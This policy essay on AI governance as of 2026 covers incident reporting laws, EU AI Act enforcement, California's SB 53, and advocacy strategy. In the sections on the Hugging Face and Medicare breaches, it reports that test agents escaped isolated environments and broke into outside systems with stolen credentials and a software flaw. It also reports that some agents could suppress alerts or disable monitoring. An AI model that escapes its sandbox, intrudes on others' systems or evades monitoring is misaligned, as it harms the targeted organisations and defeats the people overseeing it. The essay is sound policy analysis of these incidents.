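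Disclosure, confidential reporting and whistleblower protection mainly provide information. Their value depends on whether anyone can use it. Suppose that officials have a 10% chance of learning about a dangerous model in time, and that a reporting duty raises this to 50%. In a weak government, officials have a 40% chance of understanding the warning and a 20% chance of then being able to stop the danger. The duty raises the chance of stopping it by:

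(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.4 × 0.2 = 3.2 percentage points

Now suppose that better staff raise the chance of understanding the warning to 80%, and a clear legal power raises the chance of stopping the danger to 80%. The same duty then raises the overall chance of success by:

(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6 percentage points

These figures are invented, but they show why reporting can be worth having even when it looks almost useless today. In this example, reporting is worth eight times as much to the government once officials can understand a warning and act on it. An advocate who wins a reporting law but doesn't help officials build that ability would miss most of the benefit.

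Testing, audits, security and hiring make later restraint possible more directly. A regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without people who know how to test for them, and it can't prevent the spread of a model that thieves have already copied. Adopting these measures leaves open whether the government should restrain developers, but a restriction Congress later passed might fail without them.

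If the danger comes within a year or two, some measures can help much more than others. Securing model weights can help as soon as a company puts the protections in place, though it won't stop the company from releasing or misusing its own model. Whistleblower protection can also work quickly because it needs no large new agency, but the person who receives the warning may have no power to respond. An existing institute could test more models within months if it got more money and access, but a developer could still ignore its findings.

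The other measures would probably take effect later. A new audit system needs rules and trained auditors, and even then a danger might appear between audits. Hiring takes time, and new staff must learn how the government works. With disclosure, the public might learn about a serious risk only after the model is on sale. Confidential reports could reach officials earlier, but officials with no authority to delay a release might have to rely on persuasion.

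Some measures not in the table can be both safe and fairly direct. For example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus. This would make a biological attack harder whether the buyer got advice from an AI model or from a textbook, and it wouldn't require anyone to slow AI development. But it would do nothing about an AI system that escaped human control, so it can't replace oversight of AI developers.

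People who expect several years of warning can reasonably begin with the safer measures, as long as they use the time to build the government's ability to act. Those who expect the danger by 2028 have a stronger reason to accept a measure that might backfire, such as licensing. They would still benefit from testing and security, because testing helps officials decide which models to refuse a licence, and a refusal achieves little if someone has already stolen the model.

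## What AI governance has achieved so far

Some of the safer measures are already law, so people can start to check how they work in practice. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. Between those dates, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, which tested both laws more severely than planned.

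There is good evidence about which measures governments and companies have adopted and kept. There is less evidence about whether developers comply and act differently as a result, and hardly any about whether a disaster has become less likely.

### What has lasted

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI after about fifteen months. The accompanying reporting rule never took effect, so no company had to send the government test results under it. The American testing institute survived, but its name no longer includes the word "safety", and in 2026 there was still no law establishing it.

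Company promises have also been fragile. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards lasted about 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. Green-Lowe's optimistic estimate for a new law is just as long, so at best the pledge could have served as a stopgap while Congress worked on one.

Laws have done somewhat better. The European Commission's powers over the most advanced models, whose developers must address dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, took effect in August 2026. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because "high-risk" here mostly means uses such as screening job applicants, the delay matters less for catastrophic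 risk than the term suggests.

A measure's survival is poor evidence of its merit, though. Anthropic dropped the promise that could have burdened it most, and California enacted SB 53 only after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill. If demanding measures tend to fail and easy ones tend to last, the rules still in force after a few years will be those that burden companies least, and counting surviving AI laws would overstate what governance has achieved.

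### How far companies comply

The clearest figure on compliance comes from the EU, where developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. A year later, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests went only to companies that had also stayed out of informal talks with the office, so more companies may have lacked a proper summary.

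Those summaries mainly help copyright holders. Whether a company publishes a good one is not a reliable sign of how carefully it handles dangerous models.

Compliance with the safety duties is harder to see. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they meet the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents escape from tests. Signing the code evidently didn't prevent these escapes, although nobody knows whether there would have been more without it.

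Three European organisations, including CeSIA, complained in an open letter that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. CeSIA campaigns for stronger regulation, but the point is sound, because a regulator can't easily tell whether a company follows a rule if the only evidence comes from the company.

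In California, outsiders will see even less. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law (text on Counsel Stack). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. State officials can pass individual reports to legislators and the governor, but these versions may omit whatever companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Some of this secrecy is sensible, but researchers won't be able to use the summary to compare developers.

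Company safety plans are similarly hard to assess. SaferAI rated the quality of companies' risk management from what outsiders could see, and the best company scored 35%. Checking whether a company follows its plan would require access to its staff and systems.

Government testers get some access to models. The most convincing evidence that their work helps would be a dated list of faults they found and developers then fixed. If the tests took place shortly before release, even a long list would not show that they protect against damage a model can do earlier, while its developer is still testing it.

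### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased one, on a hacking benchmark. It had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

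Hugging Face, the victim, detected, contained and disclosed the attack the week before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a hospital or a small charity might not have noticed the attack.

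California's new AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This narrow definition excluded the attack, which was one of the most informative near misses so far.

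The drafters had considered accidents inside companies, and California's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved the internal use of a frontier model. But that question doesn't help if the incident falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident. The state's annual summary will cover only critical safety incidents, so the best-known AI accident of 2026 may be missing from its first official count.

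The EU's rule worked better. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

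That is the best evidence that a reporting duty worked in 2026. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition of a reportable incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a company and copies a few confidential files might cause none of these. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also reports some doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

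The Commission learned of the attack early, but this did not obviously change the outcome either. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A European association of small technology companies described Europe's response at the time as "silence". Reporting will be much more useful once officials can act on reports in the first few days, for example by warning other likely targets.

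On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's example may have encouraged it, but the EU's reporting duty or Anthropic's own policy could also explain it.

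Making reporting easier for victims would help, since one of them raised the first alarm. The EU has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model. Anyone can use its general complaints tool, but not for complaints about the duties that apply to general-purpose models. An organisation that is attacked by an AI agent but is not a customer of the developer therefore seems to have no channel designed for it.

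### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is a test of how well incidents get reported without a reporting duty designed for AI. On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government messages, which the minister released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

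| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to taking the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From then until Australia's AI Safety Institute heard | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI, rather than Australia, detected the breach, in a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email. The breach in Canberra's systems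 was therefore discovered because a company in New York had noticed a different attack, and no regulator had a part in the discovery.

A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had had a 15-day deadline like California's and the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident. Those days were about two-thirds of the time between the breach and the email.

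A reporting deadline like this can even discourage a company from looking for problems, since it can't be late in reporting something it hasn't found. To remedy this, OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI says it already does more of this monitoring than before, so the amendment might change its behaviour very little, but it would also bind less careful rivals and stop OpenAI from quietly cutting the work later.

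The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw and rated the breach's impact "low". A reporting duty should therefore name an office whose staff will read the report at once and know whom to call.

Officials also worried about publicity. The agency's head of information security said in a text message that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to close the gap before other hackers learned of it, which is a good reason for a short delay. But a government embarrassed by a breach also has a motive to hide it, so confidential reporting can't fully replace public disclosure.

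The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But the same kind of failure in a more sensitive system could have been serious, and would probably have stayed hidden just as long.

### What regulators did next

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent developers its first formal requests, which covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a German-language wire report, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

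Both companies had briefed the Commission in July, but months later it asked them how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. It evidently still lacked a full count of the incidents, so an early report gives a regulator only part of the information it needs.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Toward the end of 2026, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but might wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing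 the replies.

Four months of questions is slow compared with AI development, though not for a legal investigation, since a company can train and test new models in that time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until about February to show whether it is willing to order changes.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The suit gives some support to Thierer's view that governments can rely on existing law, because Bonta could sue even though SB 53's reporting duty did not apply. But he could sue only after an attack, and general laws do not tell a developer in advance how well it must isolate a test.

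The money at stake may also be small. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and he described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. If each incident counted as one violation, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old agent activity. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to. His request for an order that would make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments is the part of the suit most likely to affect safety.

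Bonta's claims are still allegations. He says the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta had served a subpoena in September, but his office said OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered and that the full scale of the problem was unknown. If so, even a state that could demand documents was still unsure how often OpenAI's agents had broken out.

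### Whether governance changed what companies do

OpenAI said it had changed a good deal after July, isolating its tests better and putting stronger controls on its agents. It said it was also reviewing agent activity back to November 2025 and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power used to make models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

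These steps are valuable if OpenAI has described them accurately, but it is hard to say how much governance contributed to them. OpenAI might have taken them even without AI laws, because it had just been badly embarrassed, had customers to reassure, and faced possible lawsuits from the organisations its agents had attacked.

A comparison between Europe and Australia weakly suggests that a legal duty to report incidents matters. In Europe, which had such a duty, OpenAI told officials about the Hugging Face attack before it told the public. Australia, which is only now considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, did not learn of the Medicare breach until at least 29 days after OpenAI did. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed that something had happened, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence in that case. The Medicare breach was also one of many that OpenAI's staff were working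 through, and Kwon said they had wanted to understand the facts first.

A fairer comparison may become possible, because OpenAI's review probably covered European and Australian targets in the same way. The Commission has asked where the EU was affected. If OpenAI also found European victims in August, their governments could compare how long they waited with how long Australia did. A consistently shorter wait in Europe would be decent evidence that the law changed OpenAI's conduct, since the company, the review and the type of incident would be the same.

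Most comparisons will be worse than that, because the same few companies build most frontier models and sell them nearly everywhere. If the EU makes a developer improve its tests, people in Australia benefit too, so researchers have no unregulated models for comparison. There are also few laws to study. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

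Better conduct by companies may not reduce the risk. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's findings from the autumn that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts or turn off monitoring, and that more capable models were harder to supervise. A company could therefore double its spending on monitoring and still end up with less control if its models improved faster than its monitoring.

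### What would count as evidence

If catastrophes are rare, legislators can't measure a law's effect on them by waiting to see whether one happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so legislators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law had worked.

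Smaller incidents are common enough to count. If a developer had 80 escapes one year and 40 the next, with the same amount of testing and equally good monitoring, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But monitoring rarely stays the same, especially after a new law. Suppose a developer has 400 escapes in a year and detects 20% of them, then has 200 the next year and detects 80%:

400 × 0.2 = 80 reported

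200 × 0.8 = 160 reported

Reports double even though escapes have halved. A newspaper would probably call the increase a sign that the law had failed.

A useful incident report would need to include a rough estimate of how many incidents the developer misses. Regulators could estimate this by placing harmless decoys, such as a fake company server, outside a test environment and checking how often the developer notices when an agent breaks into one. Developers would also have to report how many tests they ran, because OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs and a smaller company might run a tiny fraction of that.

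Delays are easier to measure. Regulators could record when an incident happened, who discovered it and when, when the affected organisation learned of it and when the fault was fixed. If the delays between these events shortened after a reporting law took effect, and shortened most where the law applied, that would be good evidence that conduct had changed. SB 53's form covers only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. California could add the missing dates with little effort, though they would help researchers only if the annual summary included them.

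Legislators could also write a plan for evaluating a law into the law itself. An audit requirement might apply first to a randomly chosen half of the covered developers, and to the rest a year later. With perhaps ten companies, only a large effect would be detectable, and rivals would complain about unequal treatment. A staggered start would still be more informative than starting everyone on the same day.

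Governance reduces risk *reliably* only if measures of a given kind work repeatedly, including when complying is expensive and a company would rather not. The record falls far short of that. The EU's reporting duty has one apparent success, in which two companies told officials about incidents that were about to become public anyway. SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the most important incident of its first year. Neither result shows that a disaster became less likely.

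The nuclear programme that Muehlhauser described had a much easier task because it could count dismantled warheads. AI regulators have nothing so direct to count, but a Commission order to change how a developer tests its models would at least have a date and specific terms. Officials could compare the number of escapes before and after the order if they also found out how many the developer was missing.

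## Whether political capital can be saved for later

It may take years to find out which rules work, and advocates have to decide in the meantime how hard to push. Some think every campaign uses up political capital, so they should save it for when it matters most. Others think it grows with use, like a skill, so an early campaign can be worthwhile even if its first bills fail.

### A stock or a skill

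Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI's possible effects on the economy and politics, argued for saving political capital in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, mainly because he thinks a pause would improve safety far more if it came later. Once AI can automate AI research, he expects progress to become so fast that having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously. He also expects the evidence of danger to be clearer by then, making politicians more willing to act.

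An early pause might even prevent a later one. If only the companies most worried about AI pause, the least worried start to catch up. Countries face the same problem. Whoever leads when the danger arrives could then pause for less time before a rival overtook them.

Shulman makes two exceptions. He might support a binding agreement that all the great powers backed. He was also enthusiastic about the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, because they let a government see what was happening without slowing anyone much or ruling out a later pause. But he would put an early pause far down his list of requests to policymakers, below helping governments to stop companies from cutting corners in a race.

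Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied in an online discussion that trying to time a pause this carefully is too clever. She wants to spread the idea as soon as possible, because a frightening incident will mostly help her cause if people already know that a pause could prevent one. She expects her movement to gain political capital through time and conversation. Another participant quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had cited research finding that American presidents who get bills through Congress tend to become more popular and find later bills easier to pass.

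That research is encouraging for campaigns that win. If success brings influence, a movement that keeps losing could see its influence shrink.

Shulman and Elmore are also partly talking about different things. A careful company's lead over its rivals is a stock that pausing would partly use up, but a failed campaign for a pause uses none of it. Someone could therefore accept most of Shulman's argument and still campaign now for a pause that would bind every serious developer.

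A campaign's effect on later chances may matter more than its immediate success. Suppose an early pause is worth 1 unit, a later one is worth 10, and a campaign has a 5% chance of winning the early one:

0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units

If the campaign also lowers the chance of the later pause by half a percentage point, it loses 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 units, which cancels the gain, while raising that chance by half a point would double the campaign's value. Nobody can predict such a small effect, and people who have thought about it disagree even on its direction. In a 2026 discussion, supporters of pausing soon argued that doing it once would build the machinery for pausing and show that a pause was possible. A sceptic replied that many people turned against pandemic restrictions after living through them. Another participant thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one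 as to hurt them.

In 2023, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed getting around the timing problem with a conditional pause. Much like an if-then commitment, it would begin only when tests showed a dangerous ability. Researchers would then have more capable models to study during the pause, and politicians would have more reason to extend it. A conditional pause should also be easier to agree on, because no company would have to give up anything it is already doing.

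Karnofsky (2023) reached a similar view in *We're Not Ready*, although he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause if everyone had shared his opinion of the risks. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company.) He feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips. If the public then decided that advocates had "cried wolf", progress after the ban was lifted could be faster than if nobody had paused. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad support would probably be good, but one based on an executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad.

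A conditional pause still requires an early campaign, since legislators must adopt the rule before a model reaches the trigger. But it delays the burden on careful developers until the pause is likely to be most useful, which answers much of Shulman's argument.

### Whether a campaign creates its own opponents

Green-Lowe thinks opposition to AI rules exists before anyone proposes a bill. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024. A bill takes months to pass, and a public relations firm can prepare an attack on it in a couple of weeks, so advocates can't expect to pass one unnoticed. If they kept quiet for years, people would ask why they had known about a danger and said nothing. He also argues that advocates learn mainly by doing the work. Meeting congressional staff, organising volunteers and talking to reporters builds skills and relationships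 that writing policy papers does not.

This is convincing about companies, whose interests don't depend on how advocates behave, but less so about politicians, many of whom have no firm view until a bill makes them take one. Green-Lowe has criticised advocates who pressed the Biden administration for an executive order on AI. He thought the order would reduce the risk only slightly, and that going around Congress made it harder to pass the stronger laws that would be needed later. He advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties. So he accepts that advocates can waste political capital, but he blames poor methods rather than early timing.

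SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is probably the best test of these ideas. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to publish safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, build a way to shut their models down and undergo annual outside audits (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). Supporters said it mostly turned existing voluntary commitments into law. Opponents thought it rested on alarmist fantasies and would hurt small developers who build on open models.

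The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an account of the bill from the perspective of its supporters, many of them anonymous. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after legislators changed it. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

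The bill's supporters had public opinion and the legislature behind them but could not persuade the governor. Astral Codex Ten suspects that wealthy allies swayed him, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. This is a guess from the bill's supporters, but if it is right, influence can build up over years of political work, which is a reason not to stay out of politics until the last moment.

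In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht expected the bill's defeat to do lasting harm in four ways. Politicians elsewhere could say that if even California would not accept a modest safety bill, they had no reason to try. They might also doubt that California, home to most of the leading developers, would help enforce their own rules. The companies, investors and academics who had organised against the bill would be ready to oppose the next one immediately. Computing thresholds, which Newsom had criticised in his veto message, might become politically toxic. Leicht did not conclude that attempting the bill had been a mistake.

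His warning about other governments seems too pessimistic. Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The new law kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. Experts Newsom appointed after the veto wrote a report that helped shape the law. New York and Illinois then passed their own frontier safety laws.

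Computing thresholds also survived. SB 53 uses one, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Leicht was right that opponents would be better organised. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin him with Republican voters.

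The defeat of SB 1047 therefore seems to have made it easier to pass a weaker law, but also to have strengthened the opposition. It is hard to say how much it contributed to either. The Trump administration might have fought state AI laws anyway, and a modest bill might have passed in 2024 without such a fight. SB 53 included versions of two of the separate measures Dean Ball had suggested, on transparency and whistleblowers. But without SB 1047 as a comparison, SB 53 might have looked radical.

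### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Sociologists have tested a version of that idea called the positive radical flank effect, in which the extreme wing of a movement makes its moderate wing more acceptable. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that looked for this effect, one on animal rights and the other on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

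Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose tactics and aims could each be moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

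*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the whole country was exposed to the same news, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

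These results give limited support to the idea that SB 1047 helped SB 53. In the experiments, only tactics mattered, and SB 1047 differed from SB 53 in how much it demanded. They don't show that calling for a pause makes audits look reasonable either, because most campaigners for a pause hold lawful marches rather than disruptive protests. The studies also measured public opinion of moderate groups, but public opinion didn't stop SB 1047. Californians already supported it by a wide margin, and it failed because of one politician.

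Shah granted that a blunt public campaign can put pressure on politicians while more careful advocates negotiate the details. He still opposed campaigning for public pressure to pause, because he thought companies would focus on safety work that looks good to outsiders. At worst, they might replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations departments. He thought politicians might make similar mistakes, and compared this with environmental policies such as banning plastic straws, which are popular and visible but may do little good. He expected most such campaigns to fail to reach the public, and feared that a successful one would make AI safety so controversial that governments could no longer act.

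His fear of deadlock is reasonable, but he admits that companies' work on safety was already partly for show. A subject as important as AI was also unlikely to stay uncontroversial for long.

### Preparing for a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a policy window opens when the public recognises a problem, someone has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable. Windows are short and hard to predict, so groups with a finished proposal and established relationships have a large advantage. On this view, advocates should prepare between windows, and whether they can save up goodwill matters less.

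The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the most encouraging example. Congress created it to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, and it published more than 80 recommendations in 2020. Nine months later, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders broke into American government networks through widely used software. In 2022 Congress drew heavily on the commission's work when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Over five years, the government carried out about 80% of the recommendations, according to gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how AI safety advocates could prepare for a crisis.

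The essay gives two more cases. In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, and its terms grew largely out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. Preparation worked for the people who wanted more surveillance, but that doesn't make the law wise. Legislators have little time to check a proposal during a crisis, so someone needs to look for its possible harms beforehand.

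All three were successes, so they don't show how often prepared proposals go nowhere. A crisis can also shut out unrelated measures. Green-Lowe points out that Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights in the summer of 2001 and dropped it after the September 11 attacks.

The essay acknowledges a bigger difficulty for outside advocates. In all three cases, the proposals came from people inside government or close to it. The Solarium Commission, for example, included serving members of Congress. An AI safety group has to earn that kind of access, and may need years of meetings before a legislator's staff call it first in an emergency. This supports Green-Lowe's argument about practice. It also suggests that some of the most useful early work, such as drafting short proposals and getting to know committee staff, uses very little goodwill.

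Advocacy does use up money. Green-Lowe says CAIP mainly aimed to write a bill, explain it to people and be ready for a crisis, though it also urged Congress to pass the bill at once. Since CAIP has closed, it can't advise lawmakers when there is a chance to pass legislation.

### Whether 2026 opened a window

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the incidents that followed made the problem much easier to see. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination to slow progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.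 A few days earlier, he had said that the country would not put on the brakes.

The accord could either lead to a law or take the place of one. Companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them would be unworkable. But a president who dislikes regulation can now say that the industry has already dealt with the problem.

In an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, before the breach, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In November, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau and colleagues report. That question combined two issues, and someone angry about a data centre near their home may not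 care much about AI escaping human control.

More than two dozen US House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly assess incidents in which AI systems malfunction. The caucus could give advocates the kind of inside access that the Solarium Commission had. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers.

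The November elections gave Democrats more power to block bills than to pass them. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Frightening incidents and public concern have therefore created an opportunity only for a measure that some Republicans, and probably Trump, can accept.

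States face fewer obstacles. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so several legislatures could follow California, New York and Illinois in 2027. Whether Congress should override state laws is therefore a much more important question.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

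In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, safety advocates had to decide whether to accept a deal. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors with full access to their staff and systems. Breaking the rules could have cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that an event such as a cyberattack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

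In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the federal law would have taken the place of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

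This offer was generous compared with what the White House wanted. In March the administration had published a framework for overriding state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome. In the same framework, it opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, and consumer groups attacked its preemption of state laws. Hendrix reports that the leaders of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not even "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible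 Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan.

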